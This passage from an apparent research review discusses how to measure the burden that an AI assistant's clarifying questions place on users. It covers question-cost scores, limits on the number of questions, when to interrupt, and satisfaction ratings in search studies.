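Workload ratings can show that one assistant is more tiring than another, but not how much accuracy would make up for it. Researchers can ask people to name a price, which has the problems described in the previous section, or let them choose between assistants. For example, participants who have tried two assistants could do one more paid task with either the assistant that asks three questions or the one that asks none, which comes with a smaller bonus. The researchers vary the size of the cut. If half of the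 participants choose the questions when the cut is 20 cents, a typical participant would give up about 20 cents to avoid three questions.

Wages give a cruder price for a question. Li and colleagues paid about $12 an hour, which puts a half-minute question at 10 cents whether it is sensible or infuriating. A choice experiment does measure irritation, but its participants are already being paid for their time, so they may mind a question less than someone who is trying to get home from work. A price measured in a task with a small bonus also may not apply when a mistake means a missed flight.

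### Scoring each question

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that is finer than a count but doesn't require users. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reads each optional question and gives it two scores. Readability r, from 0 to 20, reflects how easily an ordinary user could understand the message and respond. Question value v, from 0 to 10, is high only if the answer is missing from the conversation, the assistant can't look it up, the task depends on it and the user is able to supply it. The judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply, so a sensible question doesn't lose points for an unhelpful answer. The user-attention cost of a session is the sum over its questions:

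User-attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

Each question costs one unit, plus up to one unit for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable. Suppose a shopping assistant asks "Which size do you take?" and later "You said blue, is that right?" The scores below are plausible ones for the two questions, and the first pair is an example from the paper:

| Question | Readability | Value | Reading surcharge | Avoidability surcharge | Cost |
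|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which size do you take?" | 16 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| "You said blue, is that right?" | 18 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |

The two questions are equal in a simple count. But the question about the colour is a greater burden on the shopper, even though it is easier to read, because the shopper has already answered it.

The avoidability surcharge doesn't measure effort in the ordinary sense, because the colour question takes no longer to answer than the size question. The colour question also gains the assistant nothing in the outcome score, so an evaluator who subtracts the surcharge from that score partly penalises the same fault twice. The surcharge makes sense only if people find pointless questions more tiring.

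To check this, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations without knowing which policy or model had produced them. In 60 pairs, both conversations had the same number of questions but their effort scores differed by at least half a unit. Leaving out ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring overall in 75% of answers (95% interval 65% to 85%), where guessing would give 50%. Most of this agreement came from question value, which alone matched 74% of the answers. Reading effort alone and the number of words in the questions each matched 57%, which is close to guessing.

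In the other 60 pairs, one conversation had more questions. The annotators said its questions were more burdensome in 91% of answers, but said it was more tiring overall in only 63%. The number of questions is therefore a decent measure of how burdensome the questions are, but a poor measure of how tiring the whole session is.

The study had little chance of detecting an effect of length or wording, so it doesn't show that they are unimportant. The researchers matched the equal-count pairs for overall length, and the typical gap in reading effort within a pair was only 0.1 units, compared with 0.7 for value.

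A more serious weakness is that the annotators only read the conversations and did not take part in them. They never had to find an order number, wait for the assistant or stop doing something else. They could also easily see that a question was pointless, whereas a customer may not know that the assistant could have looked up the answer. Readers may therefore care more about whether a question is useful, and less about the work of answering it, than users would. There were also only two annotators, and the conversations came from only two of the models. The results show that the measure ranks conversations roughly as an outside reader would. Zhang and colleagues call for studies in which users report their own effort and fatigue.

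The choice of judge matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on question value in 90% of comparisons, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Grok 4.6, given the same instructions, agreed in 77%. Anyone who uses this measure with a different judge should first check that judge against human judgements.

### How much of the benefit survives a limit

Zhang and colleagues used the measure to test hard limits on the number of question messages. The tasks were online retail, airline and phone support, and shopping on a customer's behalf. The simulated users held back details until the assistant asked for them. The table gives averages over the eight models and the four kinds of task.

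| Questions allowed | User-attention cost saved | Task score | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |

Unlimited asking adds 14 points to the score of an assistant that can't ask. A limit of one question keeps about 7 of those points, or 49%, and cuts the effort of reading and answering questions by 73%. The limit keeps 86% of the total score, but that figure overstates how much of the benefit of asking remains, because much of the score comes from work that needs no questions, and an assistant that never asks keeps 72% of it.

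The share of the gain is the fairer figure, but it is unreliable when asking adds little. For airline tasks with one question, the estimate was 20%, with a 95% interval from −23% to 45%. The share also depends on how good the assistant is without questions. Zhang and colleagues stopped their assistants from asking, but an assistant designed to work without questions might have done better, which would make the gain from asking smaller. Publishing all three scores (unlimited, limited and no questions) is safest because readers can then work out either share.

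The averages combine tasks with very different results. With one question, the shopping assistants kept 93% of the gain from asking, because a shopper can give several requirements in one reply. Assistants in the other three kinds of task kept only 20% to 35%. In a separate test on research questions, limits of one to eight questions reduced the effort of reading and answering by only 16% and lowered the score from 32.7 to 29.6.

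### Choosing better questions

A limit controls how often an assistant asks but not what it asks. Telling assistants to ask sparingly saved only 16% of the effort. Zhang and colleagues had more success when the assistant checked each question against a record of the user's earlier answers, then approved, rewrote or dropped it. Under the same limits, this check saved a further 13% of the effort and lowered the score by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

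The value-of-information rule, which Zhang and colleagues used as a gate for questions, did much worse. Compared with unlimited asking, it raised the cost by 4% and lowered the score by 2 points. This was partly due to the set-up. In a sample of the gate's reviews, 82% of the best questions it found cleared the threshold. Confirmations and suggestions bypassed the gate, and in customer service a question that it had rejected twice was asked anyway.

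The researchers then sent every optional question through the gate, blocked the ones it rejected and added the same limits on the number of questions. The assistants asked questions about as often as assistants with only a limit, but the judge rated their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and the assistants scored 4.6 points lower at equal cost. The gate was therefore also selecting worse questions, probably because its estimates left out the stakes. It also replaced more than a third of the assistants' questions with yes/no or multiple-choice ones, which probably got less information from simulated users who answered only the exact question.

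### Questions the assistant failed to ask

Question value also has a limitation, since the judge scores only the questions that the assistant sends. An assistant can get an excellent average by asking one obviously necessary question and guessing the rest. For the shopping tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured elicitation recall, the share of the shopper's hidden requirements that come out during the conversation. Each shopper had about seven requirements, and the assistants learned only 31% of them even with unlimited questions, so on these tasks asking too little was a bigger problem than asking too much.

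Measuring recall also exposed a fault in the memory check. Assistants that used the check asked questions of higher average value but learned 23% of the requirements, compared with 28% for assistants with a limit alone. Part of the gap remained between assistants that asked equally often. The check had treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. For example, it dropped a question about the shopper's waist size as already answered because the page listed the available sizes.

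Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the assistant had to give a solid reason for dropping a question. In a test with three GPT models, recall rose from 28% to 33% and the score rose from 40.0 to 45.2. Average question value fell by 0.8 points out of 100, so an evaluator who looked only at that measure would have rejected the better assistant.

Recall can be measured only in an artificial test, because it requires a complete list of what the user wants. It also weights trivial and crucial requirements equally. With real users, the nearest substitute is to ask them afterwards what the assistant should have asked. They should see the result before they answer, as the drop from 5.3 to 3.9 in the study by Li and colleagues suggests.

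## Measuring the cost of interruption and choosing when to ask

Ratings and timings measure the work of answering a question, but they miss the disruption to any other work the user was doing when it arrived. Someone who gives an agent a long job and then turns to a spreadsheet has to leave the spreadsheet, deal with the question and remember which cell needed correcting. How disruptive this is depends partly on when the agent asks, and the agent often has some choice about that.

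### What an interruption does to the work

The most direct measure is the resumption lag, the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the interrupted task. If a user sends an answer to the assistant's question and then looks at their spreadsheet for 20 seconds before typing, the lag is 20 seconds. People also pause when nobody interrupts them, so evaluators should compare the lag with the usual pause at the same point in the task.

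Even short interruptions slow people down. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) reports an experiment at Cardiff University in which Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones interrupted people during a simple seven-step computer task. After a five-second interruption, people took longer than normal to complete the next step because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do. Users may therefore need more time to recover from a yes/no question than to answer it.

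Resumption lag does not measure whether people go back to the wrong place or never go back. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) recounts how an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist. The crew never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed. Evaluators should also count the steps that people skip or repeat after an interruption, and the tasks they abandon.

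Total task time is easier to record than either of these. Researchers normally subtract the time spent on the interruption to see whether the main task took longer. They also ask people how stressed or annoyed they were. A well-known experiment on office work found that time and stress can move in opposite directions.

### Faster work under more stress

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager just back from vacation. In each of three rounds, they had to answer 12 emails quickly, correctly and politely. One round was uninterrupted, but in the other two a "supervisor" in another room contacted them about every two minutes by telephone or instant message, and they had to respond at once. In one of these rounds the supervisor asked about human resources, such as the number of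 employees in the department that day, and in the other about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to buy for the company party.

| Average per participant | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the emails, without the interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors in emails | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
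| Stress (1 to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1 to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1 to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

When interrupted, people spent over two minutes less on the emails without making more errors. Their emails were slightly shorter, which probably explains some of the time difference. Mark and colleagues suggest that people sped up to make up for the time they expected to lose. People also reported more stress, frustration and effort when they were interrupted.

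An evaluator who recorded only time and errors would have concluded that interruptions are good for people. The times exclude the minutes spent with the supervisor, so they don't show that anyone finished the whole round sooner. They also don't rule out a resumption lag, since people may have lost time after each question and made it up by typing faster. Each round lasted only about 20 minutes, and people probably couldn't keep up that pace all day.

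The topic of the questions made no clear difference to the time. But *Effects of Instant Messaging Interruptions on Computing Tasks* (2000) found that people took longer to deal with irrelevant messages than with relevant ones, and longer to resume their task afterwards. The two results are compatible, because Mark and colleagues didn't time resumption separately. The 2000 result suggests that an assistant's clarifying questions may be especially disruptive when the user has moved on to other work, because a question that is always relevant to the job the user gave the agent is often irrelevant to what the user is doing now.

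### Natural breaks

Most work has natural breaks, such as the moment after someone sends an email or saves a file. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Iqbal, Adamczyk and colleagues (2005) that mental workload during computer tasks falls at the boundaries between tasks. People have less to hold in mind at these points, so they lose less when interrupted.

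To test this idea, Bailey and Konstan (2006) gave people six kinds of task, including adding, counting and reading comprehension, and interrupted them with news headlines or stock market problems, either between tasks or in the middle of one. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey used models of each task to predict when a person's mental load would be high or low, and found that the timing of an interruption affected people's emotional state. In *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management* (2005), Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey summarise earlier research as showing that interruptions usually harm completion time, error rate and mood, and that delaying them until a better moment reduces the harm.

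Interruptions are more disruptive at some points in a task than at others. The instant-messaging study found that people took longest to finish when a message arrived while they were evaluating something. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz found that an interruption early in a search was more likely than a later one to make people forget what they were looking for. "Early" here refers to the user's own task, which could be at any stage when an agent asks a question early in its job.

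Weng, Huber and colleagues (2017) note in *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* that visual cues about an interrupted task can help people recover. A question in a small panel that leaves the spreadsheet visible may therefore disrupt users less than the same question in a full-screen window, so evaluators should test questions in the display that users will actually see.

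### Four ways to coordinate an interruption

McFarlane compared four methods of deciding when an interruption reaches a person. His 36 participants played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch people jumping from a building. Every few seconds another task arrived, in which they had to match a shape by its form or colour. This task covered the game, which kept running.

| Method | In the experiment | For an agent's question |
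|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The matching task replaced the game at once | The question opens on top of the user's work |
| Negotiated | A brief flash announced the task, and the player chose when to do it | A small notice appears, and the user opens it when convenient |
| Mediated | Software held the task back while many people were in the air | Software holds the question until the user seems free |
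| Scheduled | Waiting tasks appeared every 25 seconds | Questions arrive together at fixed times |

Players saved the most jumpers when they could negotiate and the fewest on a schedule. Immediate interruptions got the promptest responses but also the most wrong matches, partly because players attempted more matches. The share of attempted matches that were wrong was clearly higher only than under the scheduled method. Players left more matches undone when they could negotiate than when they had to respond immediately, which for an agent would mean more unanswered questions. McFarlane recommends negotiation unless small differences in promptness are critical.

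Of the 36 participants, 17 liked negotiation best, but five liked it least. McFarlane noticed that some players resumed the game almost instantly after a matching task, as if they had been following it in their heads, while others had to look around and start again. An average resumption lag will hide such differences between players.

The game resembles driving or air traffic control more than office work. Players could lose a jumper in any second they spent away from it, whereas a spreadsheet stays as the user left it. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates how much immediate interruptions would harm most assistant users. It also made mediation look easier than it is, because the software could count the people in the air, while an assistant has to guess how busy its user is from much weaker evidence.

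### Predicting the cost of a moment

Horvitz and Apacible asked people how many dollars they would pay to avoid an interruption, and tried to predict that price from what the person was doing. They filmed two people in their offices for five hours each, while software recorded which programs they used, whether they were typing, what was in their calendars, whether anyone was talking and whether they were facing the screen. Each person then watched the video and marked when the cost of an interruption would have been low, medium or high. They also put a price on each level for each kind of interruption, such as a telephone call or an alert on the screen.

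A statistical model learned to predict the level from the recorded events. It gives each level a probability, from which the system calculates an average price:

Expected cost of interruption = Σ p(level) × price(level)

Suppose a user would pay 10 cents to avoid a question at a low-cost moment, 50 cents at a medium-cost one and $2 at a high-cost one. If the model assigns these levels probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected cost of asking is 5 + 15 + 40 = 60 cents. Two-thirds of this comes from the 20% chance of a high-cost moment. An assistant could use this figure in place of the fixed cost c in the value-of-information rule. It would then hold back some questions when the expected cost is high that it would ask when the cost is lower.

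The model identified the right level 73% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time. With computer activity alone, the model was right 64% and 60% of the time, so an assistant could get much of the benefit without the camera, microphone or calendar.

These figures probably overstate how well the model would do on a new working day. Horvitz and Apacible divided the recordings into two-second periods and tested the model on a random 15% of them, so it had usually been trained on the periods just before and after each test period. Those neighboring periods usually had the same level, since the first person's level changed only 202 times in 9,384 periods.

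The models also transferred badly between people. When Horvitz and Apacible tested each of two people's models on the other person, the models were right only 28% and 32% of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people was right 55% and 66% of the time, but those three included the two people it was tested on. An assistant would therefore probably have to learn about each user separately. *BusyBody*, by Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, describes a system that does this by occasionally interrupting users to ask how interruptible they are.

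### Live chats and background agents

A question in a live chat interrupts very little. The user has just typed a request and is waiting for the response, so the burden is mostly the effort of reading and replying. A user who is moving back and forth between the chat and a document may still have a small resumption lag.

Deciding when to ask is harder for an agent that works in the background, because a notification may pull the user away from other work, while waiting quietly may leave the agent idle until the user returns. Reducing interruptions tends to increase idle time, and vice versa, so an evaluation that measures only one will favour agents that either interrupt too often or wait too long.

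Four timestamps are enough to measure both. Here is an invented example:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent posts a question and stops working |
| 10:12:00 | The user leaves a spreadsheet and opens the question |
| 10:12:30 | The user sends an answer, and the agent starts again |
| 10:12:50 | The user makes the next change to the spreadsheet |

The agent was idle for 12 minutes and 30 seconds. The user spent 30 seconds on the question and another 20 getting back to work. If the agent could have worked on another part of the job while it waited, only the time when it had nothing useful to do should count as idle.

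Evaluators should not add the 12 idle minutes to the user's 50 seconds, because idle time harms the user only if it delays a result they are waiting for. If the user wants a report by five o'clock and the agent finishes at four, the delay does no harm. If the user comes back at 10:30 expecting a finished report and has to wait until 10:42, the delay takes up to 12 minutes of their time. Evaluators should therefore also log when the user first comes to collect the result.

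Logging the return to the spreadsheet is harder because it requires software that records what the user does outside the assistant, which many people would object to at work. In a laboratory, researchers can give participants a second task in a recorded window. In either setting, some people will answer a question and then take a break, so evaluators should report the median lag and the share of people who never resumed. They should also report the median idle time, because one question asked at six in the evening can leave an agent waiting until morning.

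### How quickly an answer loses its value

If an agent waits for a convenient moment to ask, the answer may come too late to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measured this by giving agents missing information at set points in their work. Each of the 84 tasks left out information about the goal (what to deliver), the input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule to follow) or the context. The researchers first measured how many actions an agent needed with full instructions. They then ran the incomplete version and inserted a message with the missing detail after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number. The agents could not ask questions. For comparison, agents in other runs either had full instructions or never received the missing detail.

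The experiment included more than 6,000 runs with four models, which newer ones have since replaced. The table gives the percentage of cases in which an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short tasks with software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairing code.

| Missing information | Never given | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instructions |
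|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 57 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 83 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 56 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 81 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. An agent that has built the wrong thing has to start again once it learns the goal. Information about the inputs helped less to begin with and lost its value more gradually, perhaps because agents can discover some of it by exploring.

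The table doesn't support, as a general rule, the claim in the paper's summary that clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that got the missing information at the 90% point still did 12 to 25 points better than agents that never got it. On MCP-Atlas, the results for goals come from only 18 combinations of task and model, so the difference between 39% and 40% is less than one case. The drop to 25% for inputs is about two cases out of 28.

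Some SWE-Bench Pro tasks needed only one action with full instructions, so all five messages arrived at the same point, which makes late information look better than it is. Agents on that benchmark also did better with input information at 10% than with full instructions, which suggests that chance affected these figures substantially. The steep early decline for goals on MCP-Atlas is the most convincing result.

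In a further 300 sessions on tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated office, three of the models could question a simulated user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The paper concludes that no model asked within the best window. That is correct for goals, where the window is about the first 10% of the work. For inputs, however, the paper puts the limit at about 50%, and GPT-5.2's average falls within it. The windows also come mainly from the other two benchmarks. On TheAgentCompany, telling agents the goal made no measurable difference at any point, so better timing might not have helped them.

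None of these runs placed a burden on a person. Messages carried no penalty, and the simulated user answered at once, so no agent had to wait. The results show roughly how valuable an answer is at each stage, but not the burden of getting one.

The start of the job is both the most useful and the least disruptive time to ask about the goal, because the user has usually just sent the request and is still looking at the screen. Questions about inputs can wait longer. On MCP-Atlas, agents did equally well whether they got this information 30% or 50% of the way through the task, so an agent could hold such a question for a while in case the user reaches a natural break.

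*Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani, 2005) calls this approach bounded deferral. The system holds a message back to reduce disruption, but only up to a time limit. An agent should have a short limit for questions about goals and a longer one for questions about inputs. The limit also has to be long enough in real time for the user to reach a break. If an agent gets from 30% to 50% of a job in 40 seconds, the user is unlikely to reach a break in that time.

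The agent can also keep working on its best guess while it waits, which avoids idle time but risks wasted work. On TheAgentCompany, this waste was estimated as the share of actions before the message that a fully instructed agent would not have taken. That share rose from zero when the message came at the 10% point to 22% when it came at the 90% point. These figures are upper limits, because the agent may have learned something useful from some of those actions.

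### Assistants that speak up unprompted

Kuo and colleagues built ProAIDE, an add-on that suggests code improvements in a JetBrains programming environment, to study interruptions by an assistant. Fifteen professional developers completed the five-day study while doing their normal jobs. ProAIDE showed a total of 229 small notices at three kinds of moment, and developers could open, dismiss or ignore each one.

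Developers opened 52% of the 155 notices that appeared after they committed code (saved finished work to the project's history). They opened only 31% of the 39 notices that appeared after they rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. The other 35 notices appeared after a developer typed an ambiguous request, which is when an assistant might ask a clarifying question. Developers opened 46% of these, dismissed 23% and ignored 31%.

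Kuo and colleagues attribute the differences to timing, and the result after commits fits the earlier research on natural breaks. But the moments also differed in other ways, since someone who has just rejected an AI's edit has a good reason not to want another suggestion from it. The gap between 52% and 46% is also too small to mean much with only 35 notices in one group. Rates stayed fairly stable over the five days, but the number of active machines fell from 18 to 8, and the people who stopped may have been those who found the notices most annoying.

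The study also found that developers took 45 seconds on average to respond to suggested code when ProAIDE had started the exchange, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. This is weak evidence that ProAIDE's timing was good, because it mostly offered changes that were ready to apply, while developers who asked for help more often got example code to adapt.

The most useful lesson for clarifying questions is to notify users before opening a chat. Seven developers who tried an early version found it intrusive when the chat opened by itself, and preferred a small prompt that they could accept first, as in McFarlane's negotiated method. The rates of opening and dismissing notices are less applicable, because a developer can ignore a suggestion without consequence, while ignoring a question may stop the agent. Kuo and colleagues also did not measure how long developers took to get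 back to their code, so opening a notice may still have delayed their work substantially.

Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Doing?*, tested progress updates rather than clarifying questions. They put 45 employees of an automotive company in a stationary car with a voice assistant that took 26 or 45 seconds to complete a request, such as planning a route with a charging stop. The assistant said nothing until it had finished in half of the tasks, and reported its plans and results about every five seconds in the other half. Participants also did half of the tasks while keeping a simulated car in its lane.

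Participants rated the assistant that gave updates about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale, although both versions took the same time. They also trusted it slightly more. They rated their workload about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale, mainly because they were less frustrated. The researchers had expected updates to increase workload, but extra messages during a wait don't always do so. An assistant that has to stop for an answer could at least tell the user that it has stopped and why.

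However, the updates needed no reply, and listening to "I have found the address" is easier than deciding which of two addresses is right, especially in traffic. Kirmayr and colleagues also didn't use lane-keeping performance as an outcome, so the updates may have distracted drivers without anyone noticing. The participants were also waiting for the result, whereas someone who has left an agent to work alone might find an update every five seconds unbearable.

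In interviews afterwards, participants said the assistant should ask when a request is ambiguous, however much they trust it. They wanted it to check before doing anything risky with emails or contacts, but many were happy for it to choose a fast-food stop without asking. One wanted it to remember earlier answers and ask fewer questions next time. The assistant in the experiment had never asked them anything, so their opinions were based on imagining its questions.

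## Measuring satisfaction and perceived usefulness

People who have just answered an assistant's questions can judge those questions from experience. Evaluators usually ask them about satisfaction, helpfulness or preference, and the same assistant can score differently on each.

### What each rating asks

A satisfaction rating covers the whole experience. Users usually answer "Overall, how satisfied were you?" on a scale from 1 to 5, and their answers reflect the result, the wait, the tone of the questions and probably their mood. A helpfulness rating covers only whether the assistant, or one particular question, helped with the task. Someone can find a question about party size helpful and still be dissatisfied because the restaurant was full. For a preference rating, the user chooses between two assistants or two results.

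A helpfulness rating is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020) tested a product search system that asked users one question after another. Users answered 11 to 21 questions on average, and 66% to 84% of users found the system helpful. But 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they were looking for, and some users stopped because they were tired or the questions were irrelevant. The ratings can't show whether the same users would have found the product sooner with an ordinary search box.

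The timing of a rating also matters. Right after a question, the user's irritation or interest is fresh, but they don't yet know whether answering it helped. In a test of a document-writing assistant, reported in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), one participant wrote at this stage that the questions were a sign the letter would be better than one from other chatbots. This was a prediction, and the letter could still have disappointed them. Asking for a rating after every question also interrupts the user more often.

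After a task, users know the result but may not be able to tell how much the questions contributed to it. After a session of several tasks, they can give an overall opinion but may have forgotten individual questions from the early tasks. Siro (2025) collected separate ratings for single turns and whole conversations in recommendation dialogues. For most evaluations, it makes sense to ask users about the questions and the result separately, once they have seen the result, and to leave any comparison between assistants to the end.

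### Satisfaction and helpfulness in web search

*Asking Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed figures, from a study in which 89 people completed 241 web search sessions. In each session, they worked on one of four tasks, such as gathering information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, and bookmarked the pages they thought relevant. One group used a plain search page, and the other saw a question above the results, with up to five answers to click. Clicking an answer added it to the query and ran the search again, which brought up another question.

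The questions were of high, middle or low quality. For the Bellevue task, a high-quality question was "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from. A middle-quality question asked whether the user needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a low-quality one asked what the user wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York. Two experts wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those that users in a pilot study placed in the same category. The system showed the questions in randomly assigned orders.

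After each task, people rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and helpfulness as positive, neutral or negative. The table shows sessions in which a question of one quality came at some point before a question of another quality.

| | No questions | Low before low | Low before high | High before low | High before high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 2.97 | 3.04 | 3.28 | 3.33 |
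| Helpfulness "positive" | 25% | 48% | 56% | 64% | 65% |
| Helpfulness "negative" | 50% | 47% | 40% | 27% | 27% |

People who saw at least two high-quality questions were exactly as satisfied as people who saw none, but they gave positive helpfulness ratings far more often. Satisfaction and helpfulness ratings diverged even more for low-quality questions. People who saw two of those were less satisfied than people who saw none, but gave nearly twice as many positive helpfulness ratings.

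One explanation is that the two groups were rating different things. Zou and colleagues list the possible answers to the helpfulness item but not its exact wording. People with a plain search page had no clarifying questions to rate, so they must have rated the search engine or the page, while the others may have rated the question panel. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving both groups the same item and naming in it the thing to be rated, for example "How helpful was the system in finding what you needed?"

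The paper doesn't mark any of these differences as statistically significant. In the session results, the only differences from the plain search page marked as significant are in the number of queries, the number of words in them, the summed quality of the results and how often people moved the cursor over the results. The differences in satisfaction, helpfulness, session time and the number of relevant pages found are not marked as significant.

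The groups were too small to show whether low-quality questions lowered satisfaction. The published averages imply that about 36 sessions had no questions and 73 had at least two low-quality ones. With groups that size, the observed drop in satisfaction from 3.33 to 2.97 is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of 0.1. The real uncertainty is larger, because most people contributed more than one session. The rise in positive helpfulness ratings from 25% to 65% is probably too large to be chance, but it is also the result most vulnerable to the wording problem.

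Zou and colleagues conclude that a good question can repair the damage done by an earlier bad one. Their evidence is thin, because after a low-quality question, satisfaction was only 0.07 points higher when the next question was high-quality than when it was also low-quality. Sessions whose first question was high-quality scored about 0.3 points higher than those whose first question was low-quality, whatever followed. If either effect is real, the first question probably matters more than the later ones.

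### A scoring trap

The same study shows how easily a score can make questions look better than they are. Zou and colleagues scored each page of search results with nDCG@10, a standard measure of quality. It gives credit for each relevant result in the top ten, with more credit for results nearer the top, and divides the total by what a perfect ordering would earn. A page therefore scores between 0 and 1. The researchers scored a session by adding up the scores of all its pages.

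| Average per session | No questions | Low before low | Low before high | High before low | High before high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed result quality | 0.64 | 1.97 | 2.10 | 2.09 | 2.07 |
| Queries | 1.83 | 5.89 | 6.29 | 5.95 | 6.06 |
| Result quality per query | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Seconds | 67 | 121 | 120 | 115 | 123 |
| Relevant pages found | 1.86 | 2.61 | 2.64 | 2.49 | 2.82 |
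| Seconds per relevant page | 36 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 44 |

The summed quality tripled when the system asked questions, one of the few significant results, but the number of queries tripled too. Dividing the first row by the second gives about 0.35 in every column, so the average page of results was no better with questions than without. Running the same search three times would also triple the summed quality.

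The extra queries come partly from the design, because every answered question ran another search, and partly from how the researchers grouped the sessions. The four columns with questions include only sessions in which one question came before another, which requires at least two queries. They therefore leave out anyone who found everything with the first query, while the column without questions includes such people. The totals in the paper imply that, across all sessions of people assigned to see questions, the average was about four queries, not six. An evaluator should compare everyone who was assigned to each version, including those who left early.

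Time per relevant page gives a more useful comparison. People without clarifying questions took 36 seconds (67 / 1.86) to find each relevant page. People with questions found more pages but took 44 to 46 seconds for each, about a quarter longer. The extra pages may justify the added time if the task is to find every relevant page, but not if the user needs only one address.

Speed is also a limited measure, because it can be nearly the same for questions that people rate very differently. In sessions where the system showed only low-quality questions, people needed 32 seconds per relevant page, which is faster than without questions, but they rated their satisfaction at 3.00 and 70% of their helpfulness ratings were negative. In sessions with only high-quality questions, people needed 30 seconds, rated their satisfaction at 3.65 and gave 72% positive helpfulness ratings. Each group had only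 about 25 sessions, and again no difference from the plain page was significant.

### Which questions satisfy people

A companion study, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023), also found that high-quality questions improved people's satisfaction and search performance. Low-quality and middle-quality questions did harm, and the study suggests that people may be better off with no questions than with these. The two studies have similar findings for high-quality and low-quality questions but differ on middle-quality ones. In the 89-person study, sessions with only middle-quality questions had a satisfaction score of 3.63, almost the same as for high-quality ones.

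The difference may come from the method. According to Zou and colleagues, the companion study focused on people who clicked on each kind of question, while the later one compared people according to what the system showed them. The companion study found that whether people clicked depended on things like the quality of the search results and how hard they thought the task was, so those who clicked on a mediocre question may already have been struggling. Clicks are also a poor guide to question quality. In the 89-person study, people clicked on 66% of the middle-quality questions and 63% of the high-quality ones.

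Some features of a clarifying question may help predict whether it is good before any user sees it. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, looked for such features in two collections of Bing questions that human raters had labelled good, fair or bad. Questions about a specific aspect of the query were rated higher than generic ones such as "What are you trying to do?", and questions helped most when the query was short or ambiguous. Ratings also varied with the number of answers offered. In one collection, raters labelled 65% of questions with two answers as good, compared with 75% for three, 84% for four and 85% for five. In the other, questions with three answers did best and those with two again did worst.

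The findings about wording are less reliable. "What are you trying to do?" was never rated good in one collection and always rated good in the other, which suggests there were very few examples of it. The second collection has 1,034 labelled query-question pairs but only 22 different questions, so a feature that seems to please raters may belong to only one or two popular questions.

Rahmani and colleagues then trained programs to predict the labels from these features. In one case, 97% of the questions that a program predicted to be useful had been labelled useful by raters. Such a program could help a developer remove bad questions before a user study. It can't replace the study, because the labels come from raters, not from the people who typed the queries. A rater who sees the query "monitor" and a question about screen size can tell that the question is sensible, but not whether the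 person searching had already decided on a size.

### An assistant that asks about symptoms

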